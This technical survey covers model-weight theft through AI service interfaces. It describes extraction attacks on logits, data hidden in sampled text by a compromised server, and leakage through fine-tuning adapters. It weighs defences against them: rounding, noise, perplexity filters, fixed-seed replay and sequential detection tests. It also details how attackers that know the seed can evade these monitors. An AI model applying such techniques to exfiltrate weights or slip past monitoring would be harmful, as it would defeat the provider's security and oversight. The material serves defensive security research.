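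Truncation hinders researchers who study unlikely behaviour. They may want to know whether a model would begin a harmful answer one time in a thousand or one in a billion, and the relevant token may not be among the top 20. A scoring request for that token answers the question with 16 bits of output instead of 660. But an outside querier could also use scoring requests to read out a logit vector one token at a time. Copying the last layer of the example model this way would take 819 million requests, and the ledger would again show 1.31 × 10¹⁰ bits.

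### Rounding

If the gateway rounds log-probabilities to two decimal places and reports everything below −20.47 as −20.47, each log-probability has 2,048 possible values and takes 11 bits. This shrinks the top-20 list from 660 bits to 560. Rounding to one decimal place takes 8 bits per value and saves another 60 bits. Further rounding can save little more, because the names of the tokens account for 340 of the remaining 500 bits.

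Most researchers would hardly notice if log-probabilities were rounded to two decimal places. The rounding changes each probability by at most half a percent of its value. Over a passage of 1,000 tokens the errors largely cancel, and the total log-probability is typically off by about 0.1.

The last layer remains exposed, however. Weyl's inequality limits how far small errors can move a matrix's singular values, so the drop that reveals the width survives unless the errors are large. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, using 10,000 prompts on Mistral-7B, an open model with a width of 4,096. When they added 0.1 to a random half of the logits, the drop at position 4,096 was still obvious. At 0.5 only a slight bend remained, and at 1.0 it had disappeared. Rounding to one decimal place causes errors of no more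 than 0.05, so it would probably not hide the width.

Returning fewer numbers saves many more bits than shortening each one. A researcher who wants to know which of two passages is more likely under a model needs only the total log-probability of each. A total between 0 and −20,971, in steps of a hundredth, takes 21 bits, while separate two-decimal log-probabilities for 1,000 tokens take 11,000 bits. The user could still work out a single token's log-probability by requesting totals with and without it, but that would take two requests and 42 bits.

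### Adding noise

Adding noise to the scores does not reduce the number of bits counted as output. A noisy 16-bit number still has 65,536 possible values, and an attacker on a compromised server could replace the noise with stolen data. The only purpose of noise is to make scores from an uncompromised server less useful to an outside querier, and several obvious kinds of noise fail to do that.

If the server draws new noise for every request, the attacker can repeat each prompt and average the answers. In Boyle and colleagues' tests, about 40 repetitions were enough to weaken the protection. Adding the same noise to every logit vector raises the rank by at most one. Multiplying each vector by a random factor changes its length but leaves it in the same space.

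The researchers also tried sorting the random numbers in the same order as the logits, so that the largest went to the token with the highest logit. This keeps the tokens in order and so preserves the quality of the text. But the order of the logits carries so much information about the model that the sorted random numbers alone revealed its width.

Their preferred defence derives the noise from the hidden state with a secret key. The same prompt always gets the same noise, so averaging doesn't help, and different prompts get unrelated noise. Before adding the noise, the server multiplies the logits by a random factor between 1 and 4 and applies the softplus function, log(1 + exp(x)), which squeezes low values together and keeps the order. Softplus alone wouldn't protect the model, because an attacker can invert it. When it was combined with noise of constant size, an attacker could still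 estimate the width at about 3,600, compared with the true 4,096. Normally distributed noise on a quarter of the logits withstood every attack they tried.

Mistral-7B's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, fell only from 57.78 to 56.55 percent. But its output probabilities changed much more, with an average total variation distance of 0.50 from the originals on a scale from 0 to 1. Customers who only read the text would lose little, while a researcher studying the model's confidence would get results that reflect the defence as much as the model. Additive noise of the same size also hid the width and distorted the probabilities less, with a distance of 0.14. However, it lowered the MMLU score further, to 55.28 percent, and the researchers suspect that more advanced averaging could defeat it. These experiments tested only attempts to find the width, so they don't show how well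 the defence would work against other uses of the model's output scores.

Carlini and colleagues suggested a way of disguising the model's width that distorts the scores much less. The developer adds columns to W and feeds them random numbers, small enough to have little effect on the predictions but large enough to make the columns look like real dimensions. They made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024.

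### Limiting logit bias

A logit bias is part of the request, so removing the option does not lower the maximum number of bits a reply can carry. It does make an outsider's queries less informative. All of Carlini and colleagues' attacks depend on logit bias, although they warn that free control over temperature and similar settings might also reveal logits.

People use logit bias to keep answers in a required format or to imitate fine-tuning. For some of them, a block-list, which can only forbid tokens, would be enough. Carlini and colleagues expect that this restriction would stop their attack. The block-list would need a length limit, because a user who could see the top log-probabilities and forbid every token already measured would gradually uncover the rest.

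A provider could also offer logit bias and log-probabilities but refuse to combine them in one request. According to Carlini and colleagues, this makes the attack about ten times as expensive. It remains possible because a user can raise a token's bias until the model chooses it, and the amount required shows how far its logit was below the top. The table compares their methods, with the ledger's count for a vocabulary of 100,000 added:

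| What the user sees | Queries per logit | Precision recovered | Bits counted per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| top 5 log-probabilities | 0.25 | 23.0 bits | 41 |
| top log-probability only | 1.0 | 6.1 bits | 33 |
| chosen token, best method | 3.7 | 18.0 bits | 63 |
| chosen token, binary search | 10.0 | 7.2 bits | 170 |

The interface in the second row is much stricter than a real one is likely to be. It shows a single log-probability and only lets the user lower a token's logit by exactly 1 or leave it unchanged. Lowering an unlikely token's logit makes the top token very slightly more probable, and the size of that change reveals the unlikely token's logit.

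Copying the last layer of the example model would take about 3 billion queries with the best method that uses only the chosen token. A provider could cap the number of biased requests per prompt, since the attacker needs many logits for each prompt. Carlini and colleagues point out that the cap must not depend on the model's width, or it would reveal that width. They also note that the service would have to remember every user's queries and pool them across accounts, which creates a privacy risk. A ledger needs only the number and format of the replies, so it avoids storing the prompts.

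### Logits from token choices alone

Even a complete set of log-probabilities leaves one number per prompt unknown. Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, so logits of 30 and 28 give the same probabilities as logits of 29.875 and 27.875. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that biased token choices can reveal the missing number because of the way computers round, which researchers had until recently assumed was impossible.

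In the common 32-bit format, the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at every power of two. It is 2⁻¹⁹ just below 32 and 2⁻¹⁸ just above. Suppose a user adds 2 to the first token's logit and 4 + 3 × 2⁻²¹ to the second's. With logits of 30 and 28, the first token reaches exactly 32. The second should be slightly higher, but the excess is less than half the gap above 32, so the computer rounds it down to 32. The tokens tie, and the first wins if the server's rule for ties favours it. With logits of 29.875 and 27.875, both sums stay below 32, where the same excess is more than half the gap. The computer rounds the second sum up, and the second token wins.

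By repeating such comparisons, Chen and Gong can recover the exact logits of two tokens, and the server's rule for ties between them, in at most 52 queries. Two queries select the tokens, and each of the other 50 gives a yes/no answer. Chen and Gong also proved that no method can always succeed with fewer than 46 yes/no answers.

The guarantee requires the server to always choose the token with the highest score, add the bias in a single 32-bit step, produce identical logits each time, and break ties by a fixed rule. The attacker must also know roughly where the logits lie. When the researchers dropped this last condition and searched for the range, the full procedure took 118 calls on average. It succeeded on all 128 prompts with three widely used serving programs, each running a small Qwen3 model.

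They ran every test on their own machines. Commercial servers may be harder targets, because their logits can shift slightly with the number of requests they process together. Chen and Gong saw such shifts in two small models when they changed the batch size.

The attack recovers one number per prompt that earlier methods could not. Chen and Gong used it to reconstruct the last layer of a toy model with 260,000 parameters. Only about 2 percent of the token choices went into finding the new number, and the rest went into comparing logits, as in earlier methods. The reconstruction took 96 prompts and 1.37 million token choices. The counting rule already covers this attack. Each choice counts as 9 bits because the toy model has a vocabulary of 512 tokens, so a ledger would have recorded 12.3 million bits for a layer of about 1 million bits.

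The remedy is for the server to subtract the largest logit from all the others before it adds the bias. Sets of logits that differ only by a common amount then become identical, although the differences between logits within a set remain as exposed as before. In nearly 39,000 comparisons between such sets, the usual order gave different tokens 2,578 times and the new order never did. Subtracting after adding the bias had no effect, because the rounding had already happened. Users would rarely notice the change. It altered none of 9,216 choices under random biases, and 369 of 3,168 when the researchers set the bias to produce a near tie.

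### Beyond the last layer

Attacks on production transformers have not recovered any layer before the last. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to go further, because the earlier layers are not linear and the rank argument doesn't apply to them. Researchers had previously copied entire networks through queries, but those networks were small and simple, and the attacker could make tiny changes to the numerical input and measure how the output changed. A language model accepts only whole tokens, returns scores of limited precision, and contains components such as attention that those methods can't handle.

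Just before the last layer, most models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length, so all hidden states lie on a sphere. The last layer stretches and rotates this sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse. By fitting an ellipse to the outputs, an attacker could in principle determine about half of the numbers in the unknown matrix G. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, did this for a model with 1 million parameters and a width of 64. The computing time grows with the sixth power of the width, so a model with a width of 4,096 would take about 69 billion times as long. They consider the method infeasible for production models, and propose that providers use the ellipse as a secret key to prove that an output came from their model.

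Carlini and colleagues mention another possible way to find G. Developers often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, and very few choices of G would make every recovered number fall on a permitted value. Finding the right G is computationally intractable in general, though some cases could be easier.

Other researchers study inner components in isolation. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) targets one block from the first layer of a small Qwen3 model. The attack's first stage alone uses 9.4 million queries, with outputs at 64-bit precision. The attacker queries the block directly, whereas a customer of a normal service can reach it only through tokens and sees its output only after the later layers have transformed it. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) examines when queries can recover the weights of attention,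 the component that lets a model relate tokens to one another. The paper describes its setting as somewhat simplified and without immediate implications for real systems.

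## Sampled text and checks that it came from the model

An interface that returns no scores still has to return text, and a compromised server can use that text to send out the weight file at up to 16.6 bits per token. At about four bytes per token, the terabyte a day in Rinberg and colleagues' example is 250 billion tokens a day, enough to carry a terabyte of weights in two days.

To reach that rate, the attacker would have to send strings of random tokens, which any reader would recognise as gibberish. A gateway that rejects gibberish lowers the maximum rate, and a trusted server that can work out which token the model should have chosen lowers it much further.

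### Text that only has to look normal

Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed running all outgoing text through a small language model and blocking or flagging whatever that model finds improbable. The measure is *perplexity*. If the small model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the text's perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

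A text whose tokens each have a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 typically have a perplexity of at least 100,000.

A limit on perplexity also limits how many bits a text can carry. Suppose the filter accepts a text of n tokens only if its perplexity under the small model is at most 8. Each accepted text then has a probability of at least 8⁻ⁿ under that model. The probabilities of all texts of that length add up to 1, so the filter can accept at most 8ⁿ of them. By the transcript bound, an accepted text then carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits per token. The argument works for any filter model, but a poor one assigns honest replies a higher perplexity, so the operator has to set a looser limit.

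Karvonen argued that even an imperfect filter would help. If 1 gigabyte a day went out unfiltered, copying GPT-4's weights, estimated in the proposal at 2 terabytes, would take 2,000 days. The operator could also let through 100 megabytes of flagged replies a day, since a copy would take 20,000 days at that rate, so the filter could raise many false alarms without disrupting the service. It would work alongside upload caps and the compression of honest replies.

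These estimates leave out data hidden in text that passes the check. At 3 bits per token, 250 billion tokens a day can carry 94 gigabytes, so a terabyte could still leave in 11 days. Karvonen offered no measurements, but expected that encoding so much data as natural-looking text would be extremely hard. But Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved in 2002 that, if ordinary cryptography is possible, a sender can hide almost as many bits in a text as its natural min-entropy, and an efficient check of the text would catch this sender hardly more often than it would flag an honest one. Their sender may need an impractical amount of computing time. Still, a filter that checks only the text can't guarantee a limit much below the natural randomness of honest replies.

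The outside partner can also ask for replies that are naturally very random. If the prompt asks for a list of random three-digit numbers, almost any digits look normal, and each number can carry about 10 bits.

### The seed settles almost every token

The randomness in an honest reply comes from the seed, so anyone who has the weights, the prompt and the seed can repeat the draws. Rinberg and colleagues base their defence on this *fixed-seed replay*. The gateway logs every prompt and reply with its seed and model version. An isolated verification server with trusted copies of the weights and software then reruns a random sample of the logged requests. Security staff investigate large discrepancies.

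The verification server reads the prompt and the logged reply together in a single pass, called *prefill*, which computes the logits at every position from the tokens before it. The server then repeats the random draw at each position and checks whether it gets the logged token. It doesn't generate its own reply and compare the two, because if one run continues "the cat sat" with "on" and the other with "beside", everything after that word may differ. Prefill also handles all positions in parallel, so it typically processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation.

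In the earlier example with three possible tokens, the inverse probability transform picks "Paris" for draws up to 0.844, "a" for draws between 0.844 and 0.958, and "located" for anything higher. Suppose that rounding errors can shift these boundaries by up to 0.001. If the seed gives a draw of 0.50, the verifier accepts only "Paris", so the token can't carry hidden data. If the draw falls within 0.001 of a boundary, the verifier has to accept either of two tokens, and the attacker can send one bit by choosing between them. That happens for 0.4 percent of draws, so the attacker can send an average of 0.004 bits per token, compared with 0.76 bits when the text only has to keep the natural frequencies.

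In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) developed the same technique so that customers could check whether a company runs an open model as advertised. In their experiments, over 98 percent of tokens matched the replay exactly, and where a token differed there were usually only two or three candidates. The 2026 conference version of *DiFR* adds that any logged request can be verified retroactively if the seed is known. Replay leaves the text unchanged, so unlike noise in the scores, it does not reduce quality for users. It can also reveal faults. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that stopped the model from choosing its most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks.

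A check of average likelihood is much easier to fool than replay. Karvonen and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B with its weights rounded to 4 bits and adjusted the temperature until the average likelihood of its tokens matched the original model's. A detector based on likelihood then did little better than chance, while replay still detected the altered model.

Another technique checks the model's internal calculations. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) have the server record a fingerprint of the largest values in the model's final hidden state, which a verifier can recompute up to 100 times faster than the server generated the text. In their tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision. But the fingerprint proves only that the calculation fits the text, not that the model generated the text. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, a dishonest server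 could write any text, run the model on it, and submit a valid fingerprint.

Fingerprints that reached the user would also need their own entry in a leakage ledger. At 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, they could carry 64.5 bits per token, almost four times as much as the text.

### Why honest runs differ

Replay would leave no room for hidden data if every honest run gave the same result, but results can differ because the effect of rounding depends on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only four digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,001 after rounding.

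On a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models, this order varies with the load. In mixture-of-experts models, other customers' requests can influence which experts process a token. Ong and colleagues list further causes, including the type of chip, the software version, the number of chips that share the work, and how attention is implemented. Prefill and generation also follow different computational paths, so a replay can differ from the original run even on the same machine.

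These errors usually have no visible effect, because a tiny change in the logits matters only if two tokens are nearly tied. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed and arranged the replies in a tree. About 95 percent of the points in the tree had a single continuation, 5 percent had two, and 0.2 percent had more. For Llama-3.1-8B on a machine they controlled, 99.8 percent of the points had a single continuation.

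The verifier's hardware affects how much deviation it has to tolerate. Karvonen and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, with honest replies from two types of GPU. The verifier could still recognise weights rounded to 4 bits, but its standard score could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. It could do so within a few thousand tokens when the verifier and the server used the same GPU type and software. A score that gave more weight to rare, large deviations also helped on mixed hardware.

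Thinking Machines has shown that most of the variation disappears if the software always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. This works as long as the hardware and software stay the same. Full determinism would leave only one acceptable token at every position, so the ceiling would fall to zero bits. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that it would add about 60 percent to inference time. The provider would still need logged seeds and a trusted verifier to benefit from determinism.

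### Counting the tokens a verifier would accept

For every token in the vocabulary, the verification server estimates the probability that an honest run with the logged seed would have produced it, given ordinary rounding errors. The tokens above a chosen threshold form the *admissible set* at that position, Aₜ. A reply that uses only admissible tokens can carry at most

Σₜ log₂ |Aₜ| bits,

where |Aₜ| is the number of tokens in the set. Suppose a reply of 1,000 tokens has one admissible token at 980 positions and two at the other 20. It can carry 20 bits, compared with 16,610 if the server could send anything.

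The estimate is imperfect. About 0.1 percent of correctly sampled tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B got the worst possible score, tied with a large number of tokens that the model would hardly ever choose. A threshold low enough to accept them would admit all the others as well. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a second test, the token's rank by raw logit before the random draw. With a cutoff at rank 8, the classification works like this:

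| Class | Probability under the seed | Rank by logit | Bits counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | above the threshold | any | log₂ of the admissible set's size |
| suspicious | below the threshold | within the cutoff | 3 |
| dangerous | below the threshold | beyond the cutoff | about 17 |

The rank keeps the count low for honest tokens with bad scores, since most of them are still among the model's favourites.

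### What the theorems assume

Rinberg and colleagues prove several limits on how fast an attacker can leak information. These limits require trustworthy logs, an honest verification server, and random checks that the attacker can't predict. The attacker must also have no influence over the seed, so the gateway should draw it. Otherwise, a server could try several seeds and leak information through its choice of which reply to send, and every reply would still pass the replay.

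The most general theorem holds even if both attackers know the seed. It counts replies as the perplexity argument does, but uses the probabilities of honest runs with that seed. If the verifier accepts an ℓ-token reply only when its probability is at least 2^(−ℓr), it can accept at most 2^(ℓr) such replies, so a reply carries at most r bits per token.

The theorem also gives an upper bound on the share of honest replies that the verifier rejects. The bound is the vocabulary size to the power ℓ, times 2^(−ℓr). It exceeds 1 whenever r is below 16.6 bits, so it guarantees nothing at any useful threshold, and the actual rejection rate has to be measured.

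A tighter theorem applies if the outside partner doesn't know the seed. It assumes that each position independently has q acceptable tokens with probability p, and otherwise only one. The rate is then at most

(p + δ) · log₂ q bits per token.

The researchers found that about 2 percent of the tokens in their experiments were branching points, where rounding left the choice open, so they suggest p = 0.02 and q = 2. Since log₂ 2 is 1, the limit is 0.02 + δ bits per token. With δ = 0.005, a reply of 1,000 tokens can carry at most 25 bits.

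The margin δ allows for an attacker who searches for replies with unusually many branching points. The theorem restricts this search with three further conditions:

- The seed contains more random bits than the reply could carry.
- The random numbers for each token depend on the tokens before it, so the attacker can't compute them all in advance.
- The attacker can compute only a limited number of them, in proportion to the length of the reply. A provider could enforce this by requiring the server to send tokens at a minimum speed.

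Long replies make such a search difficult. Fewer than 1 in 2,500 candidate replies of 1,000 tokens would have 40 branching points instead of the usual 20, by the inequality used in the proof.

Another theorem assumes that the server has to commit to each token before a trusted system releases the random numbers for the next. Rinberg and colleagues describe this as their stronger bound, but their formula,

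log₂ q − h(1 − p) − (1 − p) · log₂(q − 1),

where h is the entropy of a yes/no event, gives 0.86 bits per token for p = 0.02 and q = 2. That is far weaker than 0.02. The formula appears to treat a token outside the attacker's control as always wrong, although a random choice between two tokens is right half the time. With that correction, the same reasoning gives about 0.0003 bits per token.

All these figures depend on p, which comes from ordinary prompts. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find prompts with more branching points, or predict where they occur. How far this could raise the rate is unknown.

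### The measured ceiling

To measure the ceiling in practice, Rinberg and colleagues generated replies of up to 500 tokens to 500 prompts from a public collection of real conversations. They used four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, a temperature of 1 and a fixed seed. They added up the bits that the verifier would have allowed at each position rather than simulating an attack, so the ceiling also covers attacks that nobody has thought of.

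For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the total was less than 0.5 percent of what arbitrary tokens could carry, so copying the weights would take over 200 times as long. The abstract gives a false-positive rate (the share of honest tokens wrongly classed as dangerous) below 0.01 percent, while the discussion only describes it as minimal. An appendix uses a rate of 0.1 percent to illustrate a looser setting with a ceiling of 1 bit per token.

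At 250 billion tokens a day, the ceilings compare as follows:

| Condition on the text | Bits per token | Days to copy a terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| none | 16.6 | 2 |
| perplexity of at most 8 | 3 | 11 |
| replay, measured ceiling of 0.5 percent | 0.083 | 385 |
| replay, theorem's rate with δ near zero | 0.02 | 1,600 |

Replay slows the attacker by a factor of 200 compared with an interface that lets gibberish through, and by a factor of about 36 compared with a filter that already limits perplexity to 8.

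The measured ceiling also depends on how the provider treats suspicious tokens. The main results cover only settings in which fewer than 0.5 percent of honest tokens were suspicious. Each suspicious token counts as 3 bits, so they add at most 0.015 bits per token to the average. But if the provider ignores them, an attacker can make every token suspicious and send about 3 bits per token, as much as under the perplexity filter. The provider therefore has to limit the number of suspicious tokens as well as reject dangerous ones.

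The ceiling rose slightly with prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens. The experiments did not cover speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference in which a small model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Some versions accept any sufficiently likely proposal, which could enlarge the admissible sets. The verifier would also need to replay the small model's part.

### Checking some replies or all of them

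A ceiling based on replay holds only for text that passes the check. If the verification server examines a sample of replies after they have gone out, the attacker can still send anything in the unsampled replies. Sampling then protects the weights by making the attacker likely to be caught.

The required sample is small. If 1 percent of replies contain stolen data, a random sample of about 460 replies has a 99 percent chance of including at least one such reply, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. By comparison, a terabyte a day amounts to 500 million replies at the average size of 2 kilobytes that Rinberg and colleagues assume.

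Suppose the provider checks one reply in 10,000. An attacker who fills whole replies with stolen data can then expect to send about 10,000 before the verification server examines one. At 500 tokens each, those replies carry roughly 10 megabytes, or 0.001 percent of a terabyte. The attacker would lose access long before copying a large model, but could easily have copied passwords or encryption keys by then.

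Alternatively, the gateway can hold every reply until the verification server has checked it, and request a new one if the check fails. This enforces the lower ceiling directly but takes more computing power and delays the answer. False positives also become more noticeable. If the verifier wrongly rejects 0.01 percent of honest tokens, about 5 percent of 500-token replies will contain at least one such token, and those replies will have to be regenerated.

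### Evidence from many replies

Rinberg and colleagues score tokens individually and leave the provider to decide how many bad scores should trigger an investigation. This is hard to decide because a patient attacker can spread small deviations over many replies. Honest traffic also produces occasional bad scores, so a provider who reacts to every one will eventually raise a false alarm.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, designed a test that accumulates evidence across replies. In their experiments, 41 to 87 percent of honest replies contained a mismatch, depending on the model, so checking only for mismatches would be of little use. The test therefore uses the *margin*, the distance between the best and second-best token after the server has added the random noise, to measure how clearly the seed settled the choice. Among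 honest tokens, 10 to 40 percent differed from the replay when the margin was smallest, and fewer than 0.1 percent did when it was widest.

For each reply, the test records whether there is any mismatch and whether there is one above each of six increasingly wide margins, giving seven yes/no results. Before monitoring starts, the researchers use 125 trusted replies to set the margins and another 125 to estimate an upper limit, q, on how often each result is "yes" in honest traffic.

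Each of the seven results has its own evidence total, which starts at 1. After every reply, the test multiplies the total by

1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The number λ works like the stake in a bet, and the test chooses it from earlier replies only. Suppose q is 0.2 and λ is 2. A "yes" then multiplies the total by 2.6, and a "no" multiplies it by 0.6. If honest replies give a "yes" 20 percent of the time, the average factor is 0.2 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1, so the total doesn't grow on average. If every reply gives a "yes", the total passes 200 after six replies.

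The alarm goes off when the average of the seven totals reaches 200. A quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and doesn't grow on average has at most a 0.5 percent chance of ever reaching 200 (Ville's inequality). The researchers allow another 0.5 percent for the possibility that one of the limits q is too low, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long the monitoring continues.

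This guarantee holds only if the prompts, model, hardware and software stay the same as during calibration, and if the server was honest then. On a public service, customers' prompts change, and the attacker's partner can choose prompts deliberately. The provider would so have to recalibrate the test regularly or keep separate limits for different kinds of traffic.

### Attackers with and without the seed

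Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried the test on four open models. For each model, they had 250 honest replies and, for the same prompts, 250 replies containing hidden data. They drew 1,000 random sequences of 250 replies from these. Because the sequences reuse the same replies, they show how much order and selection matter but aren't equivalent to 1,000 separate deployments.

Some of the simulated attackers could see the model's logits but not the seed, so they couldn't tell which deviations would look honest. This setup is realistic only if the provider keeps the random numbers outside the compromised part of the server. At an estimated 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, the test detected these attackers in every sequence, after a median of 6 to 14 replies depending on the model. It never raised an alarm on the honest sequences.

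The researchers also used the earlier classification to build an alarm that goes off at the first dangerous token. It missed every attack without the seed, because the attackers' tokens ranked high enough to count as only suspicious. But on honest traffic, it went off in 98.4 percent of sequences for one model and in all sequences for the other three.

These false alarms are consistent with the low error rate that Rinberg and colleagues reported. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 250 replies contain about 70,000 tokens, so even a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent would produce about seven false alarms per sequence. The 98.4 percent for Llama-3.2-3B is close to the expected result if only 4 of its 250 honest replies contained a dangerous token. The hard alarm also makes limited use of the classification, because it ignores suspicious tokens. Counting them might reveal an attack that produces many.

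An attacker who knows the seed is much harder to find, because they can limit their deviations to places where honest runs also vary. The researchers tried three levels of caution on each model:

| Model | Bits per token | Sequences detected within 250 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 / 0.018 / 0.036 | 0% / 45.9% / 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 / 0.026 / 0.047 | 5.6% / 100% / 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.010 / 0.024 / 0.046 | 0% / 0% / 1.7% |
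| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.007 / 0.017 / 0.030 | 0% / 0% / 0% |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models. Their honest runs differed from the replay at 1.7 percent of tokens, compared with about half a percent for the other two, and differed more often at wide margins. This makes it easier for an attacker to pass off altered tokens as honest variation. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suspect that small rounding errors change which experts the model uses, but four models are too few to establish this.

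At 0.030 bits per token, copying a terabyte through a service that sends 250 billion tokens a day would take almost three years. Copying a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 30 replies of the length in these experiments. Replay can therefore make stealing a large weight file very slow but still fail to protect small secrets on the same server.

The simulated attackers also needed log-probabilities so that their outside partner could decode the data. Some providers already return none, and by August 2026 Google had marked them as deprecated for Gemini 3. Withholding them blocks these attacks, though a slower attack that uses only the text remains possible in principle.

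A provider can also reduce the variation that such attackers depend on. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that when several tokens are nearly tied, the server should pick one by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. The verifier could then check for that token and would less often need to accept the others.

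## Saved adapters and other training outputs

A fine-tuning service that lets users download the trained adapter returns a much larger object than text or scores. That one file can hold as many bits as hundreds of thousands of written replies.

### The size of an adapter

Suppose the base matrix W has d_out rows and d_in columns. The adapter adds the product BA, where B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns. For each adapted matrix, the file therefore holds

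r·d_out + r·d_in = r(d_in + d_out)

numbers. In the earlier example, with d_in = d_out = d = 8,192 and r = 32, that comes to about a megabyte at 16 bits per number. A model with 80 layers and seven such matrices per layer has 560 of them, so its adapter takes up 0.59 gigabytes, or 4.7 billion bits. An attacker would need about 283,000 replies of 1,000 arbitrary tokens to send as much. If a trusted server replayed the text and held it to the measured ceiling of 0.083 bits per token, the attacker would need 57 billion tokens.

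The square base matrix holds d² numbers, so the adapter is smaller by the ratio

2rd / d² = 2r / d = 64 / 8,192 = 1/128.

So 128 exports can hold as many bits as all 560 base matrices, which take up 75 gigabytes. For matrices that aren't square, the ratio of the size of a rank-r adapter to the size of its matrix is r(1/d_in + 1/d_out), so an 8,192 × 28,672 matrix is 199 times as large as its rank-32 adapter.

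Different pairs of B and A can give the same product BA, so a compromised server could send information through its choice of pair. For example, it could send one bit by choosing whether to double every number in B and halve every number in A. This choice has r² = 1,024 degrees of freedom per matrix. A gateway could remove them by rewriting every adapter in a standard form, but they make up only 0.2 percent of the numbers.

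The rest of the file is a bigger problem because readers can recognise gibberish in a text, but nobody can tell by looking what adapter weights should contain. An attacker who controls the training server could fill the whole file with pieces of the base model. The attacker would have less room if the adapter also had to work well enough to avoid complaints. But even if only a quarter of the bits could change without noticeable harm, each export could carry 147 megabytes.

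### What honest training puts in the file

On an honest server, the base weights affect the adapter only through the gradients. Each adapted matrix receives a list of numbers x from earlier in the model and turns it into y = (W + BA)x. Once the server has calculated the loss, it works backwards to find δ, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each number in y. Adding up the products over all tokens in the training batch gives

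G = Σ δ·xᵀ,

a matrix of the same shape as W. The gradient is G·Aᵀ for B and Bᵀ·G for A. Neither formula contains W itself, although W and the other weights of the model help to determine x and δ.

An adapter therefore can't be used to tell apart base models that behave identically on the training data. For example, if the third number in x is zero for every training token, the third column of W never affects the result, so the adapter would be the same whatever values that column held.

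After the first training step, the honest content can be much smaller than the file. B normally starts as all zeros and A as random numbers, so that the adapter has no effect at first. The gradient for A is then zero, so the first step changes only B. With plain gradient descent, B becomes a multiple of G·Aᵀ, and a user who downloads the file after this step can read off 32 random mixtures of the 8,192 columns of G. Tinker offers Adam, an optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into changes). Adam's first step divides each gradient by its own magnitude, which leaves little more than its sign. The 262,144 numbers in B then carry about one bit each, while the file has room for 8.4 million bits. Later steps produce more varied numbers, so this factor of 32 doesn't apply to a finished adapter.

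Exports from an honest server may still reveal more than text does. Attacks on production transformers have got no further than the last layer, but an adapter holds data from every layer it adapts, and the user chooses the training examples. The failure of attacks using text and scores to get further is therefore weak evidence about what someone could learn from many adapters trained on chosen examples. However much an export reveals, it can carry at most 4.7 billion bits.

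Even one adapter reveals the model's dimensions. The number of rows in B equals the output width of the adapted matrix, and the number of adapted matrices usually indicates how many layers the model has. A customer could read the width from the file, without the queries that Carlini and colleagues needed.

### Merged models

An adapter can't run without its base model. To get a standalone model, the user adds the adapter's update BA to the base weights W and saves the result, W′ = W + BA. Thinking Machines points Tinker customers to tools for both bare adapters and merged models. Merging is harmless there because the base weights are public. If they were protected, a customer with the merged file would have a complete working model, and one who also had the adapter could subtract BA to recover W, apart from rounding errors.

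Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed how to obtain W without the adapters. Their attacker has several merged models with the same base, each of the form W + Mᵢ, where Mᵢ is an unknown matrix of rank r or less. The method works on one layer at a time:

1. Take the average of the merged matrices as a first guess for W.
2. Subtract the guess from each merged matrix and keep only the r strongest directions of the difference. This is the estimate of Mᵢ.
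3. Subtract each Mᵢ from its merged matrix and average the results to get a better guess for W.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the guess stops changing.

Two merged models leave the answer open. Their difference is M₁ − M₂, and many pairs of low-rank matrices have the same difference. Each further model has to fit the same W, which rules out more of the possibilities. Horwitz and colleagues needed between 5 and 12 models:

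| Base model | Merged models used | Error of a tuned model | Error after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (image classifier) | 5 | −4.6 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (image generator) | 5 | −6.9 | −17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned on example dialogues | 12 | −8.7 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, then tuned on preferences | 8 | −9.9 | −22.1 |

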